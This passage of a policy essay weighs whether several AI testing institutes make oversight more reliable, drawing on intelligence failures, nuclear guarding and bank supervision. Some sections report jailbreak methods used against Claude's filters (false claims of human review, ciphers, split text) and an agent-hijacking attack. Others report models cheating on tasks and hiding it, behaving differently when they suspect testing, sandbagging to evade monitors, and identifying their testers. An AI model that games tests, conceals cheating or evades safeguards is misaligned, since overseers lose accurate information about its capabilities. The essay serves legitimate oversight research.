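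The Energy Department's separate expertise mattered because its specialists could check the tubes against the physics of a centrifuge, while most agencies had to rely on somebody else's analysis. But specialists were not always right. The Army's centre for ground weapons, which should have known rockets best, wrongly advised that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets.

Several things kept the dissent from prevailing. The estimate's main finding was the view of most agencies, although few of them knew much about centrifuges. The Energy Department accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which made its objection look like a technical detail and left only the State Department's bureau to dispute the larger conclusion. The agencies wrote the document in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted on the war. Readers of the public version learned that some specialists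 thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's own centrifuge experts.

The agencies shared a mistake elsewhere in the estimate. Several of them endorsed the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, but they were all relying almost entirely on one defector, whom German intelligence had questioned. The defector, codenamed Curveball, turned out to have made the story up. An official who receives three matching reports about an AI model would likewise need to ask how many separate tests the reports are based on.

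### What the American and British institutes found

CAISI, as the American centre was called until autumn 2026, and UK AISI have examined several of the same systems. In 2025 both tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

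UK AISI looked for ways round the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The two institutes found different problems largely because they were looking for different things. OpenAI's users gained from having both, but neither institute was checking the other's work, so the case is evidence for wide coverage rather than redundancy.

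US CAISI and UK AISI both tested the filters that block harmful exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, by writing requests in cipher, and by splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One attack led Anthropic to restructure the whole defence. But the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits these findings to "government red-teamers" in general, not to a particular institute, so outsiders can't tell how often one institute caught a flaw the other had missed.

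Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the 2026 safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may simply search harder. CAISI may also have found flaws that it could not make public, since some of its testing is classified.

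The two institutes also measured how far a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, averaged over cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered cybersecurity alone. On short tasks, DeepSeek matched a model released five months earlier, but on a simulated attack against a company network, it did worse than one released seven months earlier. The two institutes' figures are compatible because they measured different things, but an official who saw only "eight months" and "five months" might think one institute had made a mistake.

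In July 2026 the institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one shared set of results. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its overall cyber score came from a single public benchmark with 41 tasks. Working together probably helped the institutes publish sooner, within a week of the model's release. But an error in that benchmark would mislead both governments, and neither had a separate result that could reveal it.

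### Why institutes get different scores

National institutes have tested models jointly since 2024, when the British and American institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2025 a wider international exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, to improve testing methods. According to UK AISI, the institutes' international network was still working on best practice when it met in Seoul a year later.

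Testers can give the same model different scores for reasons that have little to do with the model. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, the software that lets the model use tools, and the limit on how much text the model may process. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to progress.

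The institutes could remove these discrepancies by agreeing on one procedure. Officials could then compare scores directly, and a developer could not pick the institute whose settings made its model look best. But if the common procedure set the computing limit too low, every institute would underestimate the same models, and comparing their results would not reveal the error. As a compromise, all the institutes could run a small common test to calibrate their scores, and each could choose the rest of its methods.

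### Blind spots that AI testers may share

Shared tools are the easiest common weakness to identify. The Kimi K3 assessment used a simulated network on which UK AISI had already tested other models. For tasks that required tools, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through an agent that comes with Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Testers also share data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI wrote with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several developers, using the results of one public contest. Sharing saves money and lets small institutes do work they could not afford alone, but a flaw in a shared tool or dataset affects everyone who uses it.

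Developers also decide what testers see. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring systems. Anthropic supplied documents on the design of its filters and weaknesses it already knew about, so that testers could concentrate on important areas instead of "searching blindly". This help makes each tester more effective, but it may also steer all of them towards dangers the developer has already thought of.

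A developer can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

AI graders are another likely source of shared errors. A single evaluation can produce thousands of long answers, too many for people to read, so testers often have another AI model mark them. If two institutes use the same grader, or graders trained on similar material, both may mark the same harmful answer as harmless. UK AISI has published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are. Experts could also mark a random sample of the answers to show how often a grader is wrong, though this would take some of their time.

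The model under test can mislead every tester at once. UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it, for example by exploiting a loophole in a task instead of solving it. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often omitted it. Any tester who looked only at the final score would credit the models with skills they had not shown.

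A more serious possibility is that a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this suspicion limits what the company's alignment tests can establish. When OpenAI's researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. These adversarial trials do not show that the model does this on its own initiative.

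Models can also work out a lot about who is testing them. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. If a model can recognise any test, adding more testers won't help much, because it will behave well for all of them. Records of how people use the model after release would be a better second check, since they don't depend on a convincing test.

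### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture–recapture, the ecologists' way of counting fish in a lake, can measure what two testers have both missed, but only if they search independently. If body A finds 20 flaws, body B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the bodies know of 25 flaws, so an estimated five remain unfound. The next table shows how wrong this estimate can be when some flaws are hard for both bodies to find.

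| Kind of flaw | True number | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12 | About 10 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 3 | About 0 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | About 10 |

The two lists look the same as before, so the estimate is still 30, but there are 60 flaws, and 35 of them remain undiscovered instead of five. Flaws that neither method could reveal are worse still, because they appear on neither list and the estimate omits them entirely.

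A third search with a different method can expose the problem. Suppose body C finds 12 flaws, and only four of them are among the 25 already known. That suggests A and B have found about a third of all the flaws, so the total would be around 75. This figure is rough because it is based on so few flaws, but the gap between 75 and 30 would be a sign to officials that A and B were searching in the same places.

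The estimate will instead be too high if two bodies deliberately divide the work, because few flaws will appear on both lists. If they look for entirely different things, as CAISI and UK AISI did with ChatGPT Agent, the method cannot produce an estimate.

To use capture–recapture on an AI model, the bodies would have to agree on what counts as one flaw and search the same version of the model. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly every week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds. This was a sensible way to improve the product, but later testers could no longer find the flaws that OpenAI had already fixed. The bodies would also have to keep their lists from each other until both had finished. A coordinator could collect and compare the lists, while passing anything urgent to the developer immediately. Fixing an urgent flaw early would be worth the slight disturbance to the count.

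### Which differences buy the most independence

Using different methods is the best-supported way to make overseers less likely to make the same mistakes. In engineering, instruments that measure different things are less likely to fail together than copies of one instrument, and a few AI cases suggest the same. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it looked about as capable as one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them to make the model look worse.

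GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that the model was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be correct, since a model can improve in general and get worse in one respect. An overseer that repeated OpenAI's tests would probably have missed what AISI found. In each of these cases, though, the outside tester also had different motives from the developer, so its method may not be the only reason their findings differed.

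Differences in access probably come next. Testers who need the same company's permission can all lose it on the same day. Evaluations of a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro depend least on the developer, because it has published the model in full and testers can download and run it without permission. For other models, a body with a legal right of entry and a body with voluntary access would be less likely to lose access at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that deeper access helped testers find more. This is plausible, but it concerns how good each tester is rather than how independent the testers are of each other.

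The value of separate staff depends on what they know. Knight and Leveson's programmers had varied education and experience, but several misunderstood the same points of geometry or numerical analysis and made the same mistakes. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts knew something that most other analysts did not. A second AI testing body might therefore add little if it recruited from the same few laboratories as the first, but might notice more if it hired biologists, bank-fraud investigators or former hackers. UK AISI's testers, for example, used a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave way, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

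There is less evidence that separate funding helps overseers find different dangers. More money can improve a body's work without making its errors differ more from those of other bodies. Separate funding does protect against a single political order stopping every overseer at once. In June 2026 the American administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, as Transformer reported, while UK AISI, which answers to another government, continued to publish its own.

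The engineering evidence is fairly firm that different designs work better than identical ones, but their failures are still not fully independent. The degree of independence varies by system, so Knight and Leveson's figures can't be applied to AI testing. The AI evidence is a handful of cases that developers and institutes chose to publish, which can't support a ranking with much confidence. Two institutes could improve this evidence at little expense by searching the same unchanged model with different methods, then publishing how many flaws each found and how many both found.

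## Does a second overseer make the first work harder or slacken?

An overseer that knows another body is examining the same model may relax, expecting the other to find whatever it misses, or try harder, because a rival could expose a careless report. The detection formula doesn't account for either response.

Suppose that one body working alone detects 80 percent of dangers. An equally good body joins it, both slacken, and each now detects only a share e. If their errors are independent, the pair does better than the single body did only if

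1 − (1−e)<sup>2</sup> > 0.8

which requires e to be above about 0.55. If each falls to 50 percent, the pair detects 75 percent, so the government is paying for two bodies and catching less than it did with one. The better the original body was, the less slackening it takes to cancel the gain.

| Share of dangers one body detects alone | Share each of two bodies must detect to match it | Fall in each body's performance that cancels the gain |
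|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

If the two bodies share blind spots, even less slackening is enough.

A second overseer could lead even conscientious people to test less thoroughly. Suppose a quick test detects a danger half the time and a thorough one 80 percent of the time, and the head of each body thinks the thorough test is worth running only if it raises the overall chance of detection by at least 20 percentage points. A sole overseer would choose the thorough test, because it adds 30 points. But if another body is already running the quick test, the thorough one adds only 15 points, because the other body would find half of the extra dangers anyway. Both heads therefore choose the quick test, and together they detect 75 percent of dangers, less than the 80 percent a sole overseer would detect.

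Free riding does less damage if the thorough test takes fewer resources. If a gain of 10 points were enough to justify the thorough test, one body would run it, the other would run the quick one, and the pair would detect 90 percent of dangers. If the heads expected blame for their own misses even when the other body caught the danger, each would also count the full 30-point gain from the thorough test.

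### Ting's model of redundant agencies

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to study this problem. A political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many government agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own views on policy, which may be opposed to the principal's, and they choose which policy to pursue or how much effort to make. The principal has to anticipate these choices when setting the number of agencies.

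Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agents disagree with her. It helps less if even one agent has views close to hers, and several agents may then do worse than one. An agent that wants a danger found is content for another to find it, so adding a second agent gives the first a reason to do less. An agent that does not care about the danger would have done little anyway, so the principal loses less effort by adding another.

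Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that performs badly. Gersen explains that this threat can make even unfriendly agencies follow the principal's wishes, because they compete to keep their funding, staff or jurisdiction. But he points out that principals often see only a single success or failure that several agencies produced together. A legislature can't credibly threaten the agency that missed a danger if it doesn't know which one that was.

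Ting's results follow from assumptions about how agencies behave, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. If they apply to AI, a government that trusts its testers should hesitate before adding a second, similar body. Legislators who suspect their testers of deferring to developers or to the president could gain more from adding one.

The problem of telling which agency found what is easier to fix. In 2025, Anthropic did not say which institute found each weakness. If developers named the institute each time, each government could see what its own testers contributed, and the testers would have less reason to rely on each other.

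### More guards and less security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned of three ways extra guards could make the sites less secure.

One problem Sagan identified was common-mode error. He compared guards to aircraft engines. Adding engines makes a plane less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to be destroyed by a fire in one of them. The equivalent at a nuclear site is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of having at least one is about 5 percent in a force of 50 and almost 10 percent in a force of 100.

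Another was shirking, his term for free riding. The third was overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take more risks. For example, a developer might release models sooner because two institutes had tested them. If the second institute halved the chance that a dangerous model got through, but the developer released twice as many risky models, the public would be no safer.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrated shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspected that each had been less careful because there were so many others, though they may instead have relied on the same drawings. He also added to Sagan's list the danger that dedicated employees will get around safety rules that interfere with their work,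 for instance by propping open a locked door. Developers' staff might do the same if several overseers imposed awkward procedures on them.

Other specialists thought Sagan's warning needed qualifying. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear-security scholar Bunn (2004) replied by focusing on how effective each guard is and what raises or lowers that effectiveness as the force grows. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards counted as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same doubt applies to AI testers who each cover only part of a risk. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript from Stanford University's international security centre, Sagan said the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

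Without such data, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated sites need the work of ten fully effective guards and start with eight. Managers hire more until the sites seem secure, but they notice changes only after a delay and have a limited budget. When none of Sagan's mechanisms operate, hiring solves the problem.

When new guards might be working for the attackers, security improved at first, then fell before reaching its target. The managers could properly supervise only ten guards, so infiltration became easier as the force grew. They responded to the fall in security by hiring even more guards.

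To represent shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness drops to 70 percent when there are 1.2 times as many guards as the sites need, to 60 percent at 1.5 times, and to 55 percent at twice as many or more. If the sites need ten diligent guards, 12 who shirk do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. Shirking wasted money and made infiltration worse, but it did not by itself stop the sites from reaching their target, because the managers could keep hiring.

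Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse either. Managers opened more risky facilities whenever they felt secure, which left the sites vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation therefore supported Sagan's claim about common-mode error and a weaker form of his claim about shirking.

The shirking result depends on the assumption that each guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, so adding enough guards can always make up for the shirking. A government is unlikely to keep adding AI testing bodies. If it had two where one would do, and they slackened as much as the simulated guards, together they would do the work of 1.1 fully effective bodies. Nobody has measured whether AI testers behave like this.

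Ghaffarzadegan proposed expanding supervision along with the guard force, and in the simulation this brought security up to its target. A government could check whether AI testers slacken by secretly planting known faults in models and seeing whether either body found fewer after the other began work.

### The airliner bombing attempt of December 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to detonate explosives on a Northwest Airlines flight as it descended towards Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told officers at the American embassy in Nigeria that extremists might be influencing his son. American agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack, and fragments of information about a man now believed to have been Abdulmutallab.

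Two agencies shared the job of piecing such reports together. The National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had created in 2004, had the primary role. The CIA also analysed intelligence from every source, mainly to support its operations abroad and inform its leaders. A White House review (2010) called this overlap "intentional redundancy" that should have added a layer of protection. Analysts at both agencies had access to the relevant reports, but neither agency connected them. The review also found that no part of the counterterrorism system had taken responsibility for the threat and ensured that someone followed up every lead.

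The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed 14 points of failure and similarly found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The National Counterterrorism Center told the committee that "no one entity" in the intelligence community had sole responsibility for connecting the reports or for failing to do so. The center's watchlist office processed the information other agencies sent but did not look for more.

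The State Department is the clearest example of one body relying on another. It had its own duty to judge whether a foreigner should enter the country, but it relied on the intelligence agencies' watchlist decision and left Abdulmutallab's visa in place. Even here, free riding was not the only cause, because a misspelling of his name had initially led the department to believe he had no valid visa.

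There is less evidence that the center and the CIA each slackened because of the other. Analysts at both focused on threats to Americans in Yemen, so they shared a blind spot. They also had poor search tools and thousands of other reports to read. Neither review could show how hard either agency would have worked alone.

Two members of the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, wrote that overlapping analysis was a valuable check but could not replace one primary agency with ultimate responsibility. The law had already given the center that role, but its staff still regarded the work as a team effort. The White House wanted a process that would hold agencies accountable for pursuing each important lead, and saw no need for another reorganisation. The equivalent for AI would be to assign every serious finding to a named body with a deadline, even if several bodies kept looking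 for dangers.

President Obama said the failure was systemic and "not the fault of a single individual or organization", according to ABC News' *Obama Releases Security Review of Attempted Bombing* (2010). This may have been fair, given the number of errors, but agencies that expect to share the blame for a failure have less reason to prevent one.

### Why two regulators may be harder to capture

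A second overseer can also discourage the first from deferring to the industry. Gersen cites a 1999 paper by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort for the argument that capturing several agencies costs an interest group more than capturing one.

Suppose an unfavourable report would cost a developer $100 million, and that keeping an agency quiet would take $60 million in lobbying, political support and future jobs for officials. With one agency, the developer would gain from capturing it. If two agencies could each discover and publish the same finding, silencing both would cost $120 million, and the developer would do better to accept the report. An official tempted to suppress the finding would also risk exposure by the other agency.

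This protection depends on each agency being able to raise the alarm alone. If both had to agree to stop a release, the developer would need to capture only one of them, and could choose whichever was easier. As with Katyal's rival departments, the protection also fails if one president or minister controls both agencies.

### Bank examiners who take turns

American bank supervision provides some of the best evidence on how two overseers treat the same company. A state-chartered bank answers to a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Simply comparing banks under different regulators would be misleading, because banks can choose their charter and a weak bank might look for a lenient regulator.

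A 1994 law created a way round this problem. To reduce the burden on banks, it led state and federal examiners to take turns, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The dates did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither regulator would systematically examine weaker banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings, from 1 (best) to 5, that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

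Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks. But state examiners raised ratings more often when their turn came, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

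Agarwal and colleagues considered whether a light check followed by a thorough one might be a sensible division of labour. They thought it unlikely, because state examiners became even more lenient, compared with federal ones, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed a thorough examination. Concern for the local economy was one of the main reasons for their leniency, and a shortage of money and skilled staff was another. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

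States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their failed banks cost more to wind up. These states may have differed in other ways, but the gap between state and federal ratings also predicted which individual banks would later get into severe trouble.

The study supports having a second examiner, since federal examiners noticed or acted on problems that state examiners had let pass. It offers little evidence that the presence of a tough examiner made the lenient one tougher. Before the 1994 law, banks faced both regulators in every period. Supervision became more lenient once the two took turns and the tougher one was present only half the time. By analogy, two AI institutes that took turns testing a developer's models would give weaker protection than two that each tested every model.

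In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used the same rotation to study the effects of stricter supervision in the financial crisis that began in 2008. They compared banks due for a federal examination early in the crisis with banks due for a state one. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by about three percentage points, roughly equal to the average chance. Failing banks closed more than a year sooner. They also cost the deposit insurer less, by about nine percent of the bank's assets, although this estimate comes from only 116 failures.

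Stricter supervision also slowed lending, which grew about six percentage points less at the more strictly supervised banks between 2008 and 2013. Some of the lost loans may only have kept failing borrowers afloat, but the researchers thought sound borrowers probably lost credit as well. They also suggested that strict supervisors may have closed some banks that were in better condition. A tougher AI overseer might likewise stop a larger number of dangerous models but delay some useful ones.

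A similar rotation could measure leniency among AI testers. As long as developers control which models each tester can access, a tester with mild findings may be lenient or may have received safer models. If a government assigned testers to models on a fixed schedule, it could compare their findings fairly. For the most dangerous capabilities, it could have two testers examine the same model and still learn which was more lenient.

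### When companies choose their overseer

Overlap and choice have opposite effects on the standard a company must meet. Suppose three overseers would each stop a release if they estimated the risk of serious harm to be above their own limit. Their limits are 1, 2 and 3 percent, and all three estimate the risk from a new model at 2.5 percent.

| Arrangement | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| All three examine it, and any of them can stop it | The two stricter bodies stop it |
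| The three take turns | It is released if the most lenient body's turn has come |
| The developer chooses one of them | The developer chooses the most lenient body and releases it |

In the last case, where the developer chooses its overseer, adding a stricter body would change nothing because the developer would not choose it, but adding a more lenient one would lower the standard.

Supporters of choice reply that it protects companies from oppressive regulators and encourages regulators to remove useless rules. American banks have long been able to choose between state and national charters, and some policymakers credit this with encouraging financial innovation. But regulators that want to attract companies have a reason to please them. Agarwal and colleagues report that state banking departments often advertised their "accessibility" as an advantage of a state charter. They also found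 that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were compared with federal ones.

The best-known warning is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that regulated savings banks and their parent companies. It depended on fees from the firms it supervised. The office supervised the insurance group AIG because AIG owned a savings bank, though most of AIG's business was elsewhere. In September 2008 the government had to rescue AIG after huge losses on contracts that insured other firms against defaults on mortgage investments. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

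AIG could choose its supervisor by choosing what kind of bank to own, but this does not prove that the office was lenient in order to keep AIG's fees. Officials trained to examine savings banks may not have understood the contracts, and many other regulators also underestimated mortgage risks.

Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in the same month. Both the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC oversaw it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation found that inconsistent oversight by the two agencies had delayed corrective action and contributed heavily to the failure. A second overseer therefore gives limited protection against a lenient first one unless the second can act without the first's agreement.

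After the crisis, legislators and financial experts blamed excessive overlap among bank regulators for wasted effort, inconsistent treatment and a race to the bottom, in which regulators compete by lowering their standards. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that reformers confused overlap with the separate question of whether regulators coordinate or act independently. Whether banks can choose their regulator is also a separate question from overlap. If two regulators both examine every bank, neither can win business from the other by being lenient.

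Voluntary testing already gives AI developers some choice over who tests their models. A private evaluator or government institute that finds too many problems might not receive the next model. Testers who care about their reputation may report the problems anyway, but the arrangement does not reward them for it.

### Ball's plan for competing private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that overseers compete. A government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could volunteer for oversight by one of them. The body would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

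Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough, and also objects to one on grounds of political economy. He does not claim to know which method of oversight is best, so, like Landau, he wants rival bodies to try different ones. They would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A private body could also pass safety research between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

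A body could attract developers by asking less of them. Developers would want legal protection with as little burden as possible, and the private bodies would want to be chosen. People harmed by a misused model would lose the right to sue the developer but would have no say in which body it chose. The small size of the industry adds to the pressure. If three bodies divided the five major American developers among them, at least one body would have a single client, and losing it would leave that body with no major developer to oversee.

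Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government would choose which private bodies to authorise and then oversee them. Certification would require more than ordinary care. A developer that disliked the terms could remain under the existing liability rules, so the bodies would have to compete with the status quo as well as with one another.

Government oversight would constrain the private bodies if officials sometimes examined developers' work themselves and withdrew authorisation from lenient bodies. But the Office of Thrift Supervision was a government agency that answered to Congress, and this did not prevent the failures of 2008. Officials who reviewed only the private bodies' paperwork might not notice that standards were slipping. Letting developers stay outside the scheme also encourages leniency, because it puts pressure on the bodies to ask for less.

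A government could keep private bodies competing on methods without letting developers choose among them. It could assign each developer to a body, change the assignments on a fixed schedule, and have a second body re-examine a sample of certified developers. Private bodies would then gain clients by convincing the government that their methods worked.

Developers might be less willing to join such a scheme voluntarily, because they could not avoid a body they considered incompetent or unfair. The government could offer them stronger legal protection, which would leave victims with less recourse, or make participation compulsory, which would abandon the voluntary basis of Ball's plan. It could also let developers object to one assignment but not choose the replacement.

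## Does information reach the body that can act on it?

Even a diligent and independent tester can't prevent harm unless its findings reach someone who can act on them. Sometimes nobody has collected the relevant information, as when OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs. Sometimes the people who have it don't share it. And sometimes an agency receives it but doesn't compare it with what others have sent.

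These failures need different remedies. Ordering bodies to share more information does not help if no tester has looked for the danger, and more testing helps little if nobody reads the results together. All three failures occurred in the case that shaped American thinking about information sharing.

### The two hijackers whom the CIA knew about

Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were among the five men who hijacked the airliner that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission and a joint congressional inquiry reconstructed what American agencies had known about them.

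1. In December 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted messages showing that men called Khalid and Nawaf would soon travel to Kuala Lumpur, apparently to meet other members of al-Qaeda. The NSA could have worked out Nawaf's surname from its own database. But it saw its job as answering requests from other agencies, and nobody asked.
2. In January 2000 the CIA obtained a copy of Mihdhar's passport, which contained an American visa. An FBI officer on secondment to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, and a CIA officer told him to hold it. A cable inside the CIA then reported that the FBI had the documents. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had sent them.
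3. On 15 January both men flew to Los Angeles. The CIA learned of Hazmi's flight in March but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. Later that year the two lodged in San Diego with an FBI informant, who mentioned them to the bureau only by their first names.
4. In June 2001 analysts from the CIA and FBI headquarters showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and did not mention it. The FBI analyst had read NSA reports about Mihdhar but believed she could not discuss them with criminal investigators.
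5. In late August another FBI officer on secondment to the CIA found the old cables and discovered that both men had entered the country. The agencies put them on a watchlist, and FBI headquarters asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, marking the request as routine. An agent on the Cole investigation wanted to join the search, but headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases. The job went to an agent who had never handled such a lead.

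The rule behind the last two steps was known as "the wall". Agents can get permission for intelligence surveillance on different grounds from those for a criminal search. To stop prosecutors from using such surveillance to bypass the ordinary courts, the Justice Department restricted their contact with intelligence agents. FBI staff came to believe that this also applied to criminal investigators in their own bureau. The Commission concluded that the headquarters analyst had misunderstood the rules and that the Cole agent could have joined the search.

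No such rule explains why the CIA did not share what it knew about the visa. Its officers had followed the men abroad, lost them in Bangkok and turned to other work. Nobody treated the men's arrival in the United States as a new problem for a different agency.

A merged agency might have done better in January 2000, because the news about the visa would not have had to pass between organisations. But many of the other failures happened within individual agencies. The NSA did not search its own database, the CIA did not act on a report from its own station, and the FBI kept one of its own agents out of the search. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters about extremists training at flying schools. In August the bureau's Minneapolis office arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flying student, but nobody at headquarters connected the arrest to the warning.

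A merged agency would probably have needed an internal wall, since spies and prosecutors who work together have more opportunity to get round the courts. In the 2005 paper *Calling a Truce in the Culture Wars*, Lerner preferred narrow legal changes to reorganisation. He thought the Patriot Act of October 2001, which let intelligence officers and criminal investigators exchange information, had already removed the barriers that mattered. He considered the later overhaul of the agencies sure to have costs and very uncertain to have benefits. His argument fits the events of June and August 2001 well, but not the message about the visa, which a CIA officer held back although no law required it.

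The Commission believed the FBI could have detained both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case. Nobody can know whether detaining them would have stopped the attacks.

### Pairs, hubs and leaks

If eight oversight bodies each make an agreement with every other, they need 28 agreements, because each of the eight has seven partners and each agreement serves two bodies:

8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28

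Eight oversight bodies need 28 agreements if every pair shares information directly, but only eight if they all report to a separate hub. For twenty bodies, the numbers are 190 and 20. Governments are now adding bodies and links one at a time. In July 2026, for example, Germany and France agreed that their AI safety institutes would cooperate, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The German institute was new, so every other institute that wanted to hear from it directly would need its own agreement.

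A hub also puts all the reports in one place, where somebody can compare them. If the bodies instead share information in pairs, each one can compare all the reports only if all the others send it everything.

But a hub can fail, cutting every body off from the others, and it can also hold back information. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and a private partner. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. Without a published report, the lessons were available to company representatives who attended but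 not to testers elsewhere.

Sharing also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each body has a 2 percent chance of a leak in any year, and leaks at different bodies are independent. If eight bodies hold the same secret, the chance that it leaks within a year is

1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup> ≈ 15%

Over five years it is about 55 percent. The table compares four arrangements for eight bodies that each start with one secret. We assume that a hub keeps the details to itself and sends back only warnings.

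| Arrangement | Links | Chance that a given secret leaks in a year | Most secrets one leak can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 2% | 1 |
| One hub | 8 | 4% | 8 |
| Two separate hubs | 16 | 6% | 8 |
| Everyone tells everyone | 28 | 15% | 8 |

Two hubs under different governments or ministers would make it harder for one official to suppress a finding, and would need fewer links and carry less risk than sharing among all eight bodies. But both hubs would be tempting targets, because a spy who got into either could steal all the shared information.

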